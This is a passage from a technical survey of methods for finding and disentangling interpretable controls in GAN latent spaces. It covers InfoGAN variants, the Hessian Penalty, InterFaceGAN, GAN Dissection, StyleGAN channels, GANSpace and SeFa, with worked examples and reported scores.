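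In practice, Q-networks are restricted, which may help disentanglement. Lin and colleagues analysed a common version in which Q gives each continuous code a separate Gaussian with a variance of 1. They showed that this adds a preference for codes whose remaining uncertainty fits that shape. When they let Q model correlations between the codes, the disentanglement score fell to its minimum and training broke down. The breakdown makes it hard to tell how much the restriction helps disentanglement and how much it just keeps training stable. The restriction can't pick out the right axes when the codes themselves are Gaussian, because rotating the codes and Q's estimates together leaves the total squared error unchanged.

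Nor does the objective make two codes act independently. Suppose that

smile = c1 × (1 + c2/2), age = c2

with both codes between −1 and 1. Both are perfectly recoverable: read c2 from the age, then divide the smile by 1 + c2/2 to get c1. But raising c1 by 0.1 changes the smile by 0.15 in the oldest faces and by only 0.05 in the youngest. Starting from zero, setting c1 to 1 adds 1 to the smile, setting c2 to 1 adds nothing, and setting both to 1 adds 1.5. The interaction is 0.5, and InfoGAN's extra term does nothing to reduce it.

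### Using a few labels to fix the meaning

InfoGAN also doesn't let the user choose which features its codes capture. Spurr, Aksan and Hilliges (2017), in *Guiding InfoGAN with Semi-Supervision*, found that these features could differ between training runs. Their version, ss-InfoGAN, reserves some codes for labelled features and leaves the others unsupervised. For the reserved codes, it adds two lower bounds on mutual information, one computed on labelled real images and one on generated images. The Q-network learns to predict these codes only from the labelled real images. The generator then learns to make images from which Q predicts the intended code.

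If Q learned from generated images alone, G and Q could pair categories with digits arbitrarily, such as category 3 with the digit 7. Real labels prevent this, and they can be scarce because only this part of the training needs them. The generator and the layers that Q shares with the discriminator still learn from all the images.

| Images | Labelled feature | Labels that sufficed | Share of the data |
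|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Digit | 132 | 0.22% |
| CelebA faces | Smile, open mouth, gender, attractiveness | 1,511 | 1% |
| House numbers | Digit | 7,326 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) | Type of object | 5,000 | 10% |

In Spurr and colleagues' own implementation, plain InfoGAN failed to find the labelled features on the last three datasets. The labels did not make the free codes readable, though. On CIFAR-10, a free code had no clear meaning even when every training image had a label. Training on CelebA was somewhat unstable with 1 per cent of the labels and needed 20 per cent to become stable.

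The CelebA results include small grids in which the smile code and a second code, such as the one for gender, are each off or on, with all other inputs fixed. Each grid contains the four images that the interaction formula requires. Spurr and colleagues give no attribute scores for these images, so the grids show that the combinations look plausible but not whether the effects add.

Recent work also uses outside information. *FinGAN* (2025) generates the radio signal strengths that a device would receive at a given position, and its latent code is that position's two coordinates. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) trains a GAN on images from several domains, combining domain information with a constraint that favours sparse links between latent variables and data. It supports this approach with a theory of when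 the variables can be recovered. *Knowledge-guided generative surrogate modeling for high-dimensional design optimization under scarce data* (2026) describes InfoGAN and related networks as not directly suitable for models that stand in for resource-intensive engineering simulations, especially when data are scarce.

### Scoring codes against known factors

To compare methods by more than pictures, researchers use artificial images with known factors. The usual test set is dSprites, 737,280 images of a white shape that varies in shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) introduced the most common score, known as the FactorVAE score. For a GAN, it works like this:

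1. Pick a factor, such as size, and take 100 images with the same size and random values for everything else.
2. Use the Q-network to estimate the codes of each image.
3. Compare each code's variance within this batch with its usual variance, and record which code varied least.
4. Repeat this many times with different factors, and match each code to the factor for which it most often varied least.
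5. On fresh batches, count how often this matching gives the right factor.

A perfect score is 1, and random guessing on dSprites gives 0.2. An older score uses a linear classifier trained to identify the fixed factor, but *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) reports that this score can fail when a model has separated all the factors except one.

| Network | FactorVAE score on dSprites | Source |
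|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 0.40 | Jeon and colleagues |
| InfoGAN | 0.61 | Jeon and colleagues |
| InfoGAN with steadier training | 0.82 | Lin and colleagues |
| IB-GAN | 0.80 | Jeon and colleagues |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.88 | Lin and colleagues |
| InfoGAN-CR, best network chosen without labels | 0.92 | Lin and colleagues |

The scores for the plain GAN and IB-GAN come from *IB-GAN* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025; conference version 2021). IB-GAN passes the input through a noisy intermediate code and penalises the amount of information that code carries. Because the code's capacity is limited, the network does better when separate parts of it represent separate features. The penalty needs the right weight, because at zero the method reduces to InfoGAN, and if the weight is too high the image no longer depends on the input code.

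The scores in the table may depend more on how a network is trained than on its objective. Lin and colleagues took an InfoGAN implementation with a published score of 0.59 and kept its objective, but limited how sharply the discriminator could respond to its input and adjusted the learning rates. The score rose to 0.82, about the same as the best VAEs. Their new objective then added only another 0.06. Similarly, Locatello and colleagues found that seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method for VAEs.

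### Pairs of images that share one code

InfoGAN-CR, a method from Lin and colleagues, generates two images that share the value of one randomly chosen code and draws all the other codes separately for each image. An additional network, H, predicts which code the images share, and training rewards both H and the generator when the prediction is correct. At first, each unshared code differs between the two images by at least 1.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, which makes the task easy. Training later removes this minimum gap.

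Lin and colleagues proved that, with the best possible H, this reward measures how much the image pairs that share one code differ from the pairs that share another. The theorem does not guarantee disentanglement, because a perfect H would also succeed with entangled codes. If the images reveal every code exactly, H can calculate the codes for both images and identify the one that matches, however badly each code mixes smiling with age. The scores presumably improve because a real network identifies the shared code more easily when it corresponds to something simple, such as the size of the shape.

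Lin and colleagues chose among trained networks without labels by assuming that well-disentangled networks resemble one another. They treated each network's codes in turn as the true factors, scored all the other networks against them, and picked the network with the highest average agreement. This worked very well on dSprites, and also on images of teapots, where the chosen network got a perfect FactorVAE score.

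The usual teapot images cover only some orientations, and the methods tested failed when the training images included every possible rotation in three dimensions. The result of rotating an object about two different axes generally depends on the order of the rotations, but adding two vectors to a latent code gives the same result in either order. So two latent directions can't each produce a fixed rotation about a different axis from every starting orientation.

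### Penalising interactions directly

Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, targeted interactions themselves. Their penalty is the sum of the squared mixed derivatives,

Σ (∂²G/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ)², over all i ≠ j

for each output value of the generator, and they take the largest of these sums. The effects add exactly when it is zero everywhere.

Calculating every mixed derivative during training would take too long, so they use a shortcut. They choose a random direction v whose entries are all 1 or −1 and measure the curvature of the output along it:

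vᵀHv ≈ [G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv)] / ε²

With two latent variables, this curvature is H₁₁ + H₂₂ + 2H₁₂ if the entries of v have the same sign, and H₁₁ + H₂₂ − 2H₁₂ if they don't. The difference between the two depends only on the mixed derivative, H₁₂. In general, the variance of the curvature over random directions is twice the sum of squared mixed derivatives, and two random directions are usually enough for an estimate. The step ε is 0.1, large enough to cross some ReLU kinks.

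Peebles and colleagues tested the penalty on ProGAN, a generator for high-resolution images, with 12 latent variables. They measured the mixed derivatives of every pixel value in 100 generated images. The table below covers two datasets, a mixture of shoe photographs and outline drawings, and CLEVR-Complex, which has simple rendered scenes with two objects. For each dataset, it gives the share of pixel values whose largest second derivative is with respect to a single latent variable, then the average size of these single-variable derivatives relative to the mixed ones.

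| Training | Shoes and outlines | CLEVR-Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ProGAN | 66.0%, ratio 1.7 | 63.8%, ratio 1.5 |
| With InfoGAN's term | 63.2%, ratio 1.6 | 66.0%, ratio 1.6 |
| Fine-tuned with the Hessian Penalty | 81.0%, ratio 4.5 | 85.4%, ratio 3.0 |

InfoGAN's term left the interactions almost unchanged, as its derivation would suggest. This version used Gaussian codes and a squared error, so it couldn't favour the right axes either. The Hessian Penalty reduced the relative size of the interactions but didn't remove them. The ratio in the table compares interactions with curvature, so it doesn't measure their size relative to the effects. A latent variable with a perfectly steady effect has a second derivative of zero, however large the effect is.

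On the shoes, one latent variable controlled the type of image. It gave an outline drawing below zero and a photograph above zero, and larger positive values changed the shoe's style and colour. Peebles and colleagues varied it together with a second variable that controlled the shoe's height, and the height changed without the image switching between drawing and photograph. This tests two controls at once, though the result is again shown only in pictures. In CLEVR-Complex, a single variable changed the colour of both objects, even though their colours are independent in the data. Image quality can also suffer. On the shoes, the Fréchet inception distance rose from 14.0 to 17.3.

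For some features, such as position, pixel changes also should not be additive. If one latent variable moves a white disc on a black background to the right and another moves it up, changing both should shift the disc's coordinates by exactly the sum of the two effects. The resulting image has a single disc at the top right. Adding the two pixel changes would instead produce one disc on the right, another at the top and a patch darker than black at the starting point. A strict penalty on non-additive pixel changes would therefore penalize an ideal pair of controls. Peebles and colleagues apply their penalty to the network's earlier layers, which avoids this problem if those layers represent position so that the two movements add.

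Wei and colleagues make a related criticism. Their own penalty, OroJaR, encourages perpendicular effects by adding up the squared overlaps between columns of the Jacobian, the matrix J of first derivatives,

[(∂G/∂zᵢ) · (∂G/∂zⱼ)]², over all i ≠ j

at several layers of the generator. Two variables may both affect the same pixel, as long as their overlaps cancel across the whole image. The moving disc meets this condition, because rightward and upward shifts change some edge pixels in the same direction and just as many in opposite directions.

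In Wei and colleagues' example images from dSprites, the Hessian Penalty mixes position with rotation and size with shape, while OroJaR separates all five factors. They also use a variation predictability score, which is higher when a network can more easily identify which latent variable changed between two images. On CLEVR-Complex, plain ProGAN scored 25.5, InfoGAN 27.9, the Hessian Penalty 42.9 and OroJaR 48.8. But OroJaR had the worst Fréchet inception distance of the four, 10.7 against 4.2 for InfoGAN.

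Wei and colleagues argue that OroJaR also pushes the mixed derivatives towards zero. They assume that the first derivatives barely change between neighbouring codes, but a mixed derivative measures that change. The clock hand from the previous section is a counterexample, though OroJaR may still reduce interactions in practice.

### Confining a code to part of the image

People usually name features that occupy a definite place, such as a fringe of hair. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Where and What?*, built this into the generator. Each code changes the strength of the channels at one layer, but only inside a mask:

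new features = (1 − mask) × old features + mask × changed features

The mask is an average of soft-edged rectangles, and training determines where their edges fall. On faces, masks for hair mostly covered the top of the image, while the masks for turning and tilting the head both covered most of the face and so overlapped. Codes whose masks don't overlap can't interact at that layer, but they may interact in later layers, which mix neighbouring positions. The network also calculates each mask from the incoming features, so one code can shift another code's mask.

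Zhu and colleagues combined the masks with a training loss that favours simple changes. They generate two images that differ in one code. The Q-network has to estimate that code accurately in both images, but for each of the other codes only the average of its two estimates has to be right. The loss therefore penalises errors in estimating the changed code more heavily, which pushes the generator to give that code an easily recognisable effect.

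An experiment on two codes that controlled the colours of a wall and a floor supports the preference for simplicity. Across rotations of the axes, the total visible change along them was smallest when each axis controlled only one of the colours. In this experiment, visible simplicity therefore distinguished these axes from the rotated ones, which statistical independence can't do.

Using both the loss and the masks raised the FactorVAE score on drawings of coloured 3D shapes to 0.92, from 0.84 for InfoGAN. On dSprites, the loss alone raised the score from 0.65 to 0.84, but adding the masks reduced it to 0.81, because a shape that can appear anywhere has no fixed region. In a network trained on shoes and outlines, reversing the sign of one code turned a shoe into an outline, much as in Peebles and colleagues' experiment.

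### What a high score leaves untested

The FactorVAE score depends only on which code varies least when one factor is held constant. If fixing size cuts one code's spread to 30 per cent of normal while the others stay at 100 per cent, that code gets full credit, even though it still responds to other factors. *Relevance Factor VAE* (2019) found that a score based on varying one factor and holding the others constant agreed better with visual judgements.

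The score also tests how well the Q-network reads existing images, and calculating it doesn't involve changing any codes. A high score therefore doesn't show how far a given change in a code moves a feature, or whether the same change has the same effect from another starting point. The score also doesn't cover code values outside the training range, or compare the effect of changing two codes together with the sum of their separate effects.

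The test images are also unusually favourable. dSprites contains every combination of its factors in equal numbers, so a generator can use a separate, independent code for each factor without producing anything unrealistic. Lin and colleagues also gave InfoGAN-CR exactly as many codes as there were factors. In photographs of people, the number of factors is unknown and some combinations are rare or missing, as in the earlier example of long-haired men.

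## Finding controls in finished image generators with labels

A researcher can also leave a finished generator unchanged, label many of its images, and look for patterns in the codes that produced them. The labels may come from a classifier, a program that marks the objects in an image, or people. Mistakes and gaps in the labels can carry over to the controls.

### A flat boundary through latent space

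Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced a method called InterFaceGAN. They applied it to a ProGAN trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-resolution celebrity photographs. Its codes contain 512 numbers from a standard Gaussian. The method has five steps:

1. Generate 500,000 faces from random codes.
2. Score every face with a classifier trained on labelled photographs. The attributes are pose, smile, age, gender and glasses.
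3. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
4. Fit a flat boundary that separates the codes of these two groups, using 70 per cent of them and saving the rest for testing.
5. Find the vector n that is perpendicular to the boundary and has length 1. To edit a face, add a multiple of n to its code.

The boundary passes very close to the zero code, so the signed distance from it to a code z is simply

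d = n·z

A positive distance for glasses predicts that the face has them, and a negative distance predicts that it doesn't. The size of the distance is supposed to show how strongly the feature is present. Shen and colleagues assume that the attribute score f is proportional to the distance d, so f = λd for a positive constant λ. Adding αn to the code then adds α to the distance and λα to the score. For example, a face at −0.5 should have no glasses, and adding 1.5n should move it across the boundary to +1.

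The sign of the distance agreed with the classifier almost perfectly on clear-cut faces, and less well on the 480,000 faces outside the two extreme groups:

| Attribute | Agreement on clear-cut faces | Agreement on the other faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pose (left or right) | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
| Glasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

The first column covers only the top and bottom 2 per cent of scores. Some of the disagreements in the second column may be the classifier's mistakes on ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones. As a rough guide, if distances and age scores both followed bell curves with their cut-offs in the middle, 75.3 per cent agreement would mean a correlation of about 0.71, so distance would account for only half of the variation in age scores.

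Still, moving along n changes the image gradually. The pose boundary came from only two labels, left and right, yet moving across it turned the head smoothly. The method also produced many faces with glasses and some in near-profile, although both were rare in the training photographs. In the same way, Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 badly generated faces by hand and found a "quality" direction that repaired some of the generator's mistakes.

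The edits stop working if the steps are too large. Since n has length 1, the distances of random codes from the boundary follow a standard Gaussian, so 95 per cent lie within 2 of it and fewer than one in a million lie beyond 5. Shen and colleagues found that faces pushed past about 5 no longer looked like the same person.

### Correlated attributes and the projection

Some of the five directions are not perpendicular to each other. For two directions n1 and n2 of length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is n1·n2, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Shen and colleagues compared this cosine with the correlation between the two attributes' scores across the generated faces. The values are positive for each pair among being older, being male and wearing glasses.

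| Attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |

No cosine involving pose or smile was larger than 0.10 in size. The two columns are similar because the linear model predicts that they should be equal. For a standard Gaussian code, the average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix, so the covariance between two distances is

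E[(n1·z)(n2·z)] = n1·n2

Each distance has a variance of 1, so this is also their correlation.

These correlations come from the training data. In *InterFaceGAN*, the journal version of the work, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) found very similar correlations in the real photographs, where older men are more likely to wear glasses. They also found that smiling and gender are unrelated in CelebA-HQ but related in FFHQ, the more varied collection of faces used for StyleGAN. So two attributes may be entangled in one generator but not in another just because the training photographs differ.

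To change attribute 1 without attribute 2, Shen and colleagues subtract the overlap:

n1′ = n1 − (n1·n2)n2

A step along n1′ leaves the distance to the second boundary unchanged, because n2·n1′ = n1·n2 − n1·n2 = 0. For example, let the gender direction be n2 = (1, 0) and the age direction n1 = (0.5, 0.87). Their cosine is 0.5, close to the measured value, and the corrected direction is

n1′ = (0.5, 0.87) − 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.87)

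Adding 2n1 to a code raises the age distance by 2 and the gender distance by 1. Adding 2n1′ raises the age distance by only 1.5 but does not change the gender distance. To raise the age distance by the full 2 along n1′, the code has to move 2.3 units through latent space instead of 2. This distance grows quickly as the two directions overlap more. At a cosine of 0.9, the same change requires 4.6 units, which is close to the limit at which faces lose their identity. If the two directions are identical, n1′ is zero and provides no direction in which to move the code.

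To protect several attributes, the method subtracts the part of n1 that lies in the space spanned by all their directions. Subtracting the overlaps one at a time works only if the protected directions are perpendicular to each other. In Shen and colleagues' examples, the original glasses direction also made faces older and more male, while the corrected one added glasses with much less change in age or gender. In one image, though, the hair blended into the background, which they could not protect because they had no direction for it.

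### Where the projection fails

The correction keeps the distance to a feature's boundary constant, which is useful only if that distance tracks the feature. It fails for StyleGAN's intermediate vector w. The age and glasses directions there are almost perpendicular, so the projection subtracts almost nothing, yet moving along the age direction still adds glasses. A perpendicular step couldn't add glasses if they depended only on the distance to the glasses boundary. Shen and colleagues conclude that StyleGAN has learned an age direction that includes glasses.

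In z, by contrast, the projection did separate age from glasses in the StyleGAN example. So w is better by most measures, particularly for long steps, but the projection works only in z.

The cosine also can't show when changing one feature affects a second but not the reverse, since n1·n2 is the same in both orders. When Shen and colleagues moved ProGAN codes along the age direction, the glasses score barely changed, but moving along the glasses direction raised the age score a lot. Part of this difference could be a floor effect, since few faces have glasses and a small push towards them may not change the score.

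If f = λd were exactly true, the effects of any two directions would simply add, because a linear function has no interactions. We can check this with one of Shen and colleagues' experiments on StyleGAN, in which they moved w along each attribute's direction in all 18 layers, and then separately in each of five groups of layers. The table compares the average change in the score from editing all 18 layers with the sum of the average changes for the five groups.

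| Attribute | All layers together | Sum of the five separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Smile | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Age | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Gender | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Glasses | 0.41 | 0.52 |

For every attribute, the joint effect is 21 to 28 per cent smaller than the sum of the separate effects, probably because the scores have a ceiling. If the scores are probabilities and half the faces already have the attribute, no edit can raise the average by more than about 0.5. The scores therefore don't add, but these results don't establish whether the visible changes do.

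The layer results also help locate the controls. Layers 0 and 1 alone gave a pose change of 0.42, and layers 2 and 3 alone gave a gender change of 0.44. The last ten layers had almost no effect on any of the five attributes, presumably because they mostly determine texture and colour, which no classifier measured.

### Steering with edited copies of the image

Finding the control for a feature doesn't require a classifier if ordinary image software can change that feature. In *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019) studied zoom, shift, rotation, brightness and colour without one. They mainly used BigGAN, a generator that takes a code and one of 1,000 ImageNet categories, such as "robin" or "laptop".

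To find a zoom direction v, they generate an image, enlarge it with software, and use the enlarged copy as the target. Training leaves the generator alone and adjusts v to minimise the average of

‖G(z + αv) − edit(G(z), α)‖²

over random codes z and amounts of zoom α. This is the squared difference between the pixels of the steered image and those of the target. The step size for zoom is logarithmic, so a fourfold zoom takes twice the step of a twofold zoom. For a shift, the target slides sideways or up and down, leaving an empty strip. The loss ignores this strip, and the generator has to invent something to fill it. When a daisy moved down, sky appeared above it, and when it moved up, grass appeared below.

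For colour, the software adds a separate amount to the red, green and blue channels, and training finds all three directions together from random combinations:

z + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃

This is unusual because the objective rewards the three directions for working in combination as well as individually. Brightening all three channels equally increases the overall brightness.

The same direction may not suit every starting code, so Jahanian and colleagues also tried non-linear walks. A small neural network takes a code and returns a slightly changed one, and repeating this four or five times covers the full range. Using z + αF(z) instead, where F is a network, would still give a straight line. Two shifts of 10 pixels must equal one shift of 20, which forces F to return the same direction after the first step as before it. When they compared zooms, the non-linear walk came closer to the requested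 amount than the straight walk, which fell short, but its images were less realistic.

Both kinds of walk work only over a limited range. Zooming in on a Persian cat enlarged it only up to a point, and zooming out too far made the image unrealistic. Shifts could move the main object's most common position from the centre to somewhere between 30 and 70 per cent of the way across the image. Moving along the rotation direction did not rotate a pizza.

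The limits differ between categories. One direction made jellyfish redder but left goldfinches yellow. Another turned red sports cars blue but did not turn fire engines blue, which are nearly always red in the training photographs. In the interaction formula, the joint effect of changing the category and adding a colour direction differs from the sum of their separate effects.

Jahanian and colleagues tested this explanation on 100 categories. For each, they measured how far the walk could move the average of a property in the two opposite directions, and how much that property varied in the training photographs. The correlations across categories were:

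| Property | Straight walk | Non-linear walk |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Sideways shift | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Vertical shift | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Zoom | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Robins, for example, appear at similar sizes in the training photographs, and the generator could zoom on them only slightly. It could zoom much more on laptops, which appear at many sizes. But judging by the squared correlations, variation in the training data accounts for only 8 to 36 per cent of the differences between categories.

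A further experiment supports a causal link between the variety of the training data and how far images can be transformed. Jahanian and colleagues trained one DCGAN on handwritten digits and another on the same digits plus edited copies. The second gave larger and cleaner transformations, and training the direction and the generator together improved them further. All three approaches failed on CIFAR-10 photographs, so more varied data may not be enough for harder images. The range of the data is also not always a strict limit. In StyleGAN, a colour direction produced green faces, which don't occur in its training set.

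### Switching internal units off and on

A boundary or a walk shows how a code affects the final image, but not which parts of the generator produce that effect. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) searched ProGANs trained on scenes such as kitchens, churches and living rooms for individual units (channels inside the generator) that correspond to objects.

The first stage finds units that match an object. Each unit has a small map of how active it is at each position. The method enlarges this map to the size of the image and marks the pixels where the activity exceeds a threshold. A segmentation network, which labels every pixel with the object it belongs to, marks the pixels that show an object such as a table. The match is the area where the two marked regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. If the unit's region covers 30 pixels, the table covers 40,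 and they share 20, the match is 20/50, or 0.4.

The best table unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 across tables of different colours and shapes, seen from different viewpoints. In one layer of that generator, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of them, and in a living-room generator 65 of 512 matched sofas. Units that matched objects or their parts were almost absent from the first layer and most common in layers 4 to 7. Units in later layers responded to edges, materials and colours.

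A matching unit may only accompany tables without helping to draw them. The second stage therefore forces a set of units to zero, or to the average activity they have where the object is present, and counts the object's pixels each time. The causal effect is

(average amount of the object with the units on) − (average amount with them off)

There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, so Bau and colleagues did not test them all. They gave every unit a weight between 0 and 1, adjusted the weights to increase the causal effect while keeping the weights small, and selected the 20 units with the largest weights.

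Turning off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from images of conference rooms, but only shrank tables and chairs. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that a generator can't easily omit an object that nearly always appears in its training scenes, much as BigGAN can't easily recolour a fire engine.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues later turned off the 20 units that best matched trees in a generator of church scenes (*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, 2020). Across 10,000 images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3 per cent. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. This is good evidence that the units affect trees in particular, although almost half of the tree pixels remained.

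The effect of switching units on depended far more on the surroundings. The same 20 door units, set to the same values, produced doors whose size and style suited each building. The units worked especially well on top of an existing window, but almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree. When Bau and colleagues traced the change through the network, it grew until layer 12, even where no door appeared, and then shrank in the last layers. The units' effect therefore depends on what the rest of the network is generating at that spot, so it can't simply be added to the effect of another control.

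A unit can be a good predictor of a feature without being necessary for it. The clearest example is a unit in a generator of kitchen images. Bau and colleagues used the unit's peak activity to guess whether an image contained a large window, and were right 78.2 per cent of the time. Yet the generator often drew large windows while the unit was inactive, so other units must be able to draw them too.

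Dissection can also be used to improve a generator's images. In about ten minutes, Bau and colleagues picked out 20 units that were active in badly drawn areas. On the images that activated these units most, turning them off improved the Fréchet inception distance from 43.16 to 27.14, while turning off 20 random units gave 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired image 72.4 per cent of the time.

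### Single style channels in StyleGAN2

Turning a unit off is a crude change that may produce values no latent code would. Adjusting one of StyleGAN2's style values is gentler, since it makes one channel stronger or weaker. Wu and colleagues found these values easier to interpret than z or w, and developed two ways of finding useful ones.

The first method finds channels that act on one part of the image. For each channel, it calculates how much every pixel would respond to a tiny change in the channel's style value, then compares the most responsive area with regions, such as hair or mouth, marked by a segmentation network. A channel counts as local if the same region is the most affected in more than half of 1,000 images and no other region ranks first more than half as often.

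| Generator | Channels tested | Local channels |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 (30.9%) |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15.3%) |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (7.8%) |

The face generator's 3,040 colour-conversion channels all affected the image more widely. Many of the local channels are very specific. Separate channels control whether an ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring. But some local channels have no obvious meaning. Of the ten most local channels for each region of the face, Wu and colleagues judged between four and ten to be meaningful, depending on the region.

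Their second method starts from example images. To find a channel for grey hair, it measures how far each channel's value in grey-haired faces lies from its average over all faces, in standard deviations. It then divides the average of these differences by their spread. A channel that averages 3 standard deviations above normal with a spread of 0.5 scores 6. One with the same average but a spread of 3 scores only 1, because its value varies more from one grey-haired face to another.

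Wu and colleagues used 1,000 examples per attribute to score channels, then examined the 30 highest-scoring ones by eye. For 16 of 26 attributes, including smiling, grey hair and glasses, they found at least one channel that cleanly controlled the attribute by itself. The top-ranked channel did so for 14 of those 16. In tests on sideburns, smiles and grey hair, 20 examples were enough to put a correct channel in the top five more than 92 per cent of the time, if the search covered only channels local to the right area. InterFaceGAN, by comparison, used 20,000 labelled faces for each direction.

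The ten failures included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Youth has no channel of its own, but wrinkles, grey hair and glasses each do, and all three correlate with age. "Young" may therefore describe several features that tend to occur together rather than a single feature. Similarly, high cheekbones tend to occur with smiles.

Wu and colleagues also compared their single channels with InterFaceGAN's directions for gender, grey hair and lipstick. They adjusted the step sizes so that each method changed the target attribute's score by the same amount, then measured the changes in the other attributes. The single channels changed the other attributes less at every strength tested. Good channels exist for these three attributes, so the result may not extend to an attribute like "young". Pairs of channels for the same region, such as two that affect hair, also appear to work independently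 of each other, but the only evidence they give for this is pictures.

### Biased classifiers and missing labels

The classifiers used to find these controls are often trained on the same kinds of correlated photographs as the generators. Wu and colleagues' lipstick classifier could label a man wearing strong lipstick as wearing none, and their grey-hair classifier could make the same mistake with grey-haired women. A direction fitted to such labels would partly be a gender direction, even in a generator that kept gender and lipstick perfectly separate. Testing the direction with the same classifier can't reveal the problem.

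Wu and colleagues reduce the error by measuring how much the classifier's logit changes between the original face and the edited one, regardless of whether the logit crosses zero. This helps if the bias shifts all of a man's lipstick scores by the same amount, but not if the classifier also responds less strongly to lipstick on men. Wu and colleagues also avoid very strong edits, because classifiers give unpredictable scores to unrealistic images.

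In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) labelled 5,000 StyleGAN2 faces using paid raters instead of classifiers, with five ratings per face for each attribute. They fitted a direction to each attribute and made it perpendicular to the boundary normals of the others, much as in InterFaceGAN. Shortening the hair had also made faces look more masculine, and this correction made that side effect much less noticeable.

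They then built 1,000 sets of eight faces, each set covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance, and had people rate all of these faces too. The edits did not always work. In one set, raters saw a man where the generator should have produced a woman. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore used the raters' judgments as the correct labels. Sets like these contain every combination that the interaction formula needs, with human scores for each.

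They made the faces to test gender classifiers, and the results illustrate why changing a feature is more informative than finding it in existing photographs. On photographs of members of parliament, the classifiers made the most errors on darker-skinned women, but skin colour and hair length were correlated in those photographs. In the generated sets, changing skin colour had no consistent effect on the errors, whereas shortening women's hair increased them.

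Even these sets were not perfectly controlled. Beards and make-up still varied with gender, and statistical adjustment can only correct for differences that people have rated. Balakrishnan and colleagues realised that earrings might have affected their results, but they had not asked about earrings.

Segmentation networks have similar gaps. Bau and colleagues asked people to describe the image areas that activated each of 512 units in a living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The segmentation network had no confident label for 47 of these. One of the 47 responded consistently to the white bars above and below letterboxed pictures, a feature missing from the network's list of objects.

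## Finding directions in finished image generators without labels

Methods that rely on labels can find only features that somebody thought to list, and nobody had listed the white bars in the living-room images. Several methods therefore look for directions first and label them afterwards. They choose directions by a numerical criterion that requires no knowledge of faces or kitchens, and people then look at the images to decide what each direction does.

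### GANSpace: where the codes spread most

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads most. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. On z itself PCA is useless, because a standard Gaussian cloud spreads equally in every direction. StyleGAN's mapping network turns this round cloud into a stretched cloud of w vectors, and Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, applied PCA to that:

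1. Draw a million random codes z and compute w for each.
2. Find the principal components of these w vectors.
3. To edit an image, add a multiple of one component to its w, either at every layer or only at some of them.

BigGAN has no w, so the procedure takes a detour:

1. Draw random codes z and record the activations they produce in the first linear layer.
2. Find the principal components of the activations.
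3. Draw new codes, and calculate the position x of each one's activations along a component.
4. Find the direction u that minimises the sum of ‖ux − z‖² over these codes. Adding a multiple of u to z makes the edit.

In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the first 100 of the 512 components account for 85 per cent of the variance in w. In every generator that Härkönen and colleagues examined, large changes in viewpoint and layout came only from the first 20 components. In one test, they kept the first eight components of a cat image fixed and randomised the other 504. The cat and its background changed, but the pose and camera angle stayed roughly the same. When they randomised only the first eight, the pose changed and the appearance stayed. Using eight random directions instead did not separate pose from appearance in this way.

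A single component often mixes features, though. The second one for faces turned the head and changed the person's apparent gender. Applying it only to the first three layers gave a purer rotation. Another component changed hair colour when applied to just two layers. Härkönen and colleagues compared some of their edits with those of InterFaceGAN and of Jahanian and colleagues, and judged by eye that their own were slightly more entangled. They gave no attribute scores.

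The usable range also varies between components. The first ten or so gave realistic images up to about 2 standard deviations either way, while one that controlled the roundness of the face worked at up to 20. Later components have smaller standard deviations, so moving 20 standard deviations along one may not be far in latent space.

### SeFa: where the first weights respond most

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, needed no samples at all. Their method, SeFa, uses only the weights of the generator's first step, which multiplies the code by a matrix A and adds an offset b. Moving the code by αn changes the result from Az + b to

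A(z + αn) + b = (Az + b) + αAn

The change, αAn, is the same for every starting code. If An is zero, moving along n does nothing to the image. SeFa looks for the opposite case, the unit vector n with the largest ‖An‖². Since ‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn, the problem is to maximise

nᵀAᵀAn − λ(nᵀn − 1)

where the Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the unit length. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

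AᵀAn = λn

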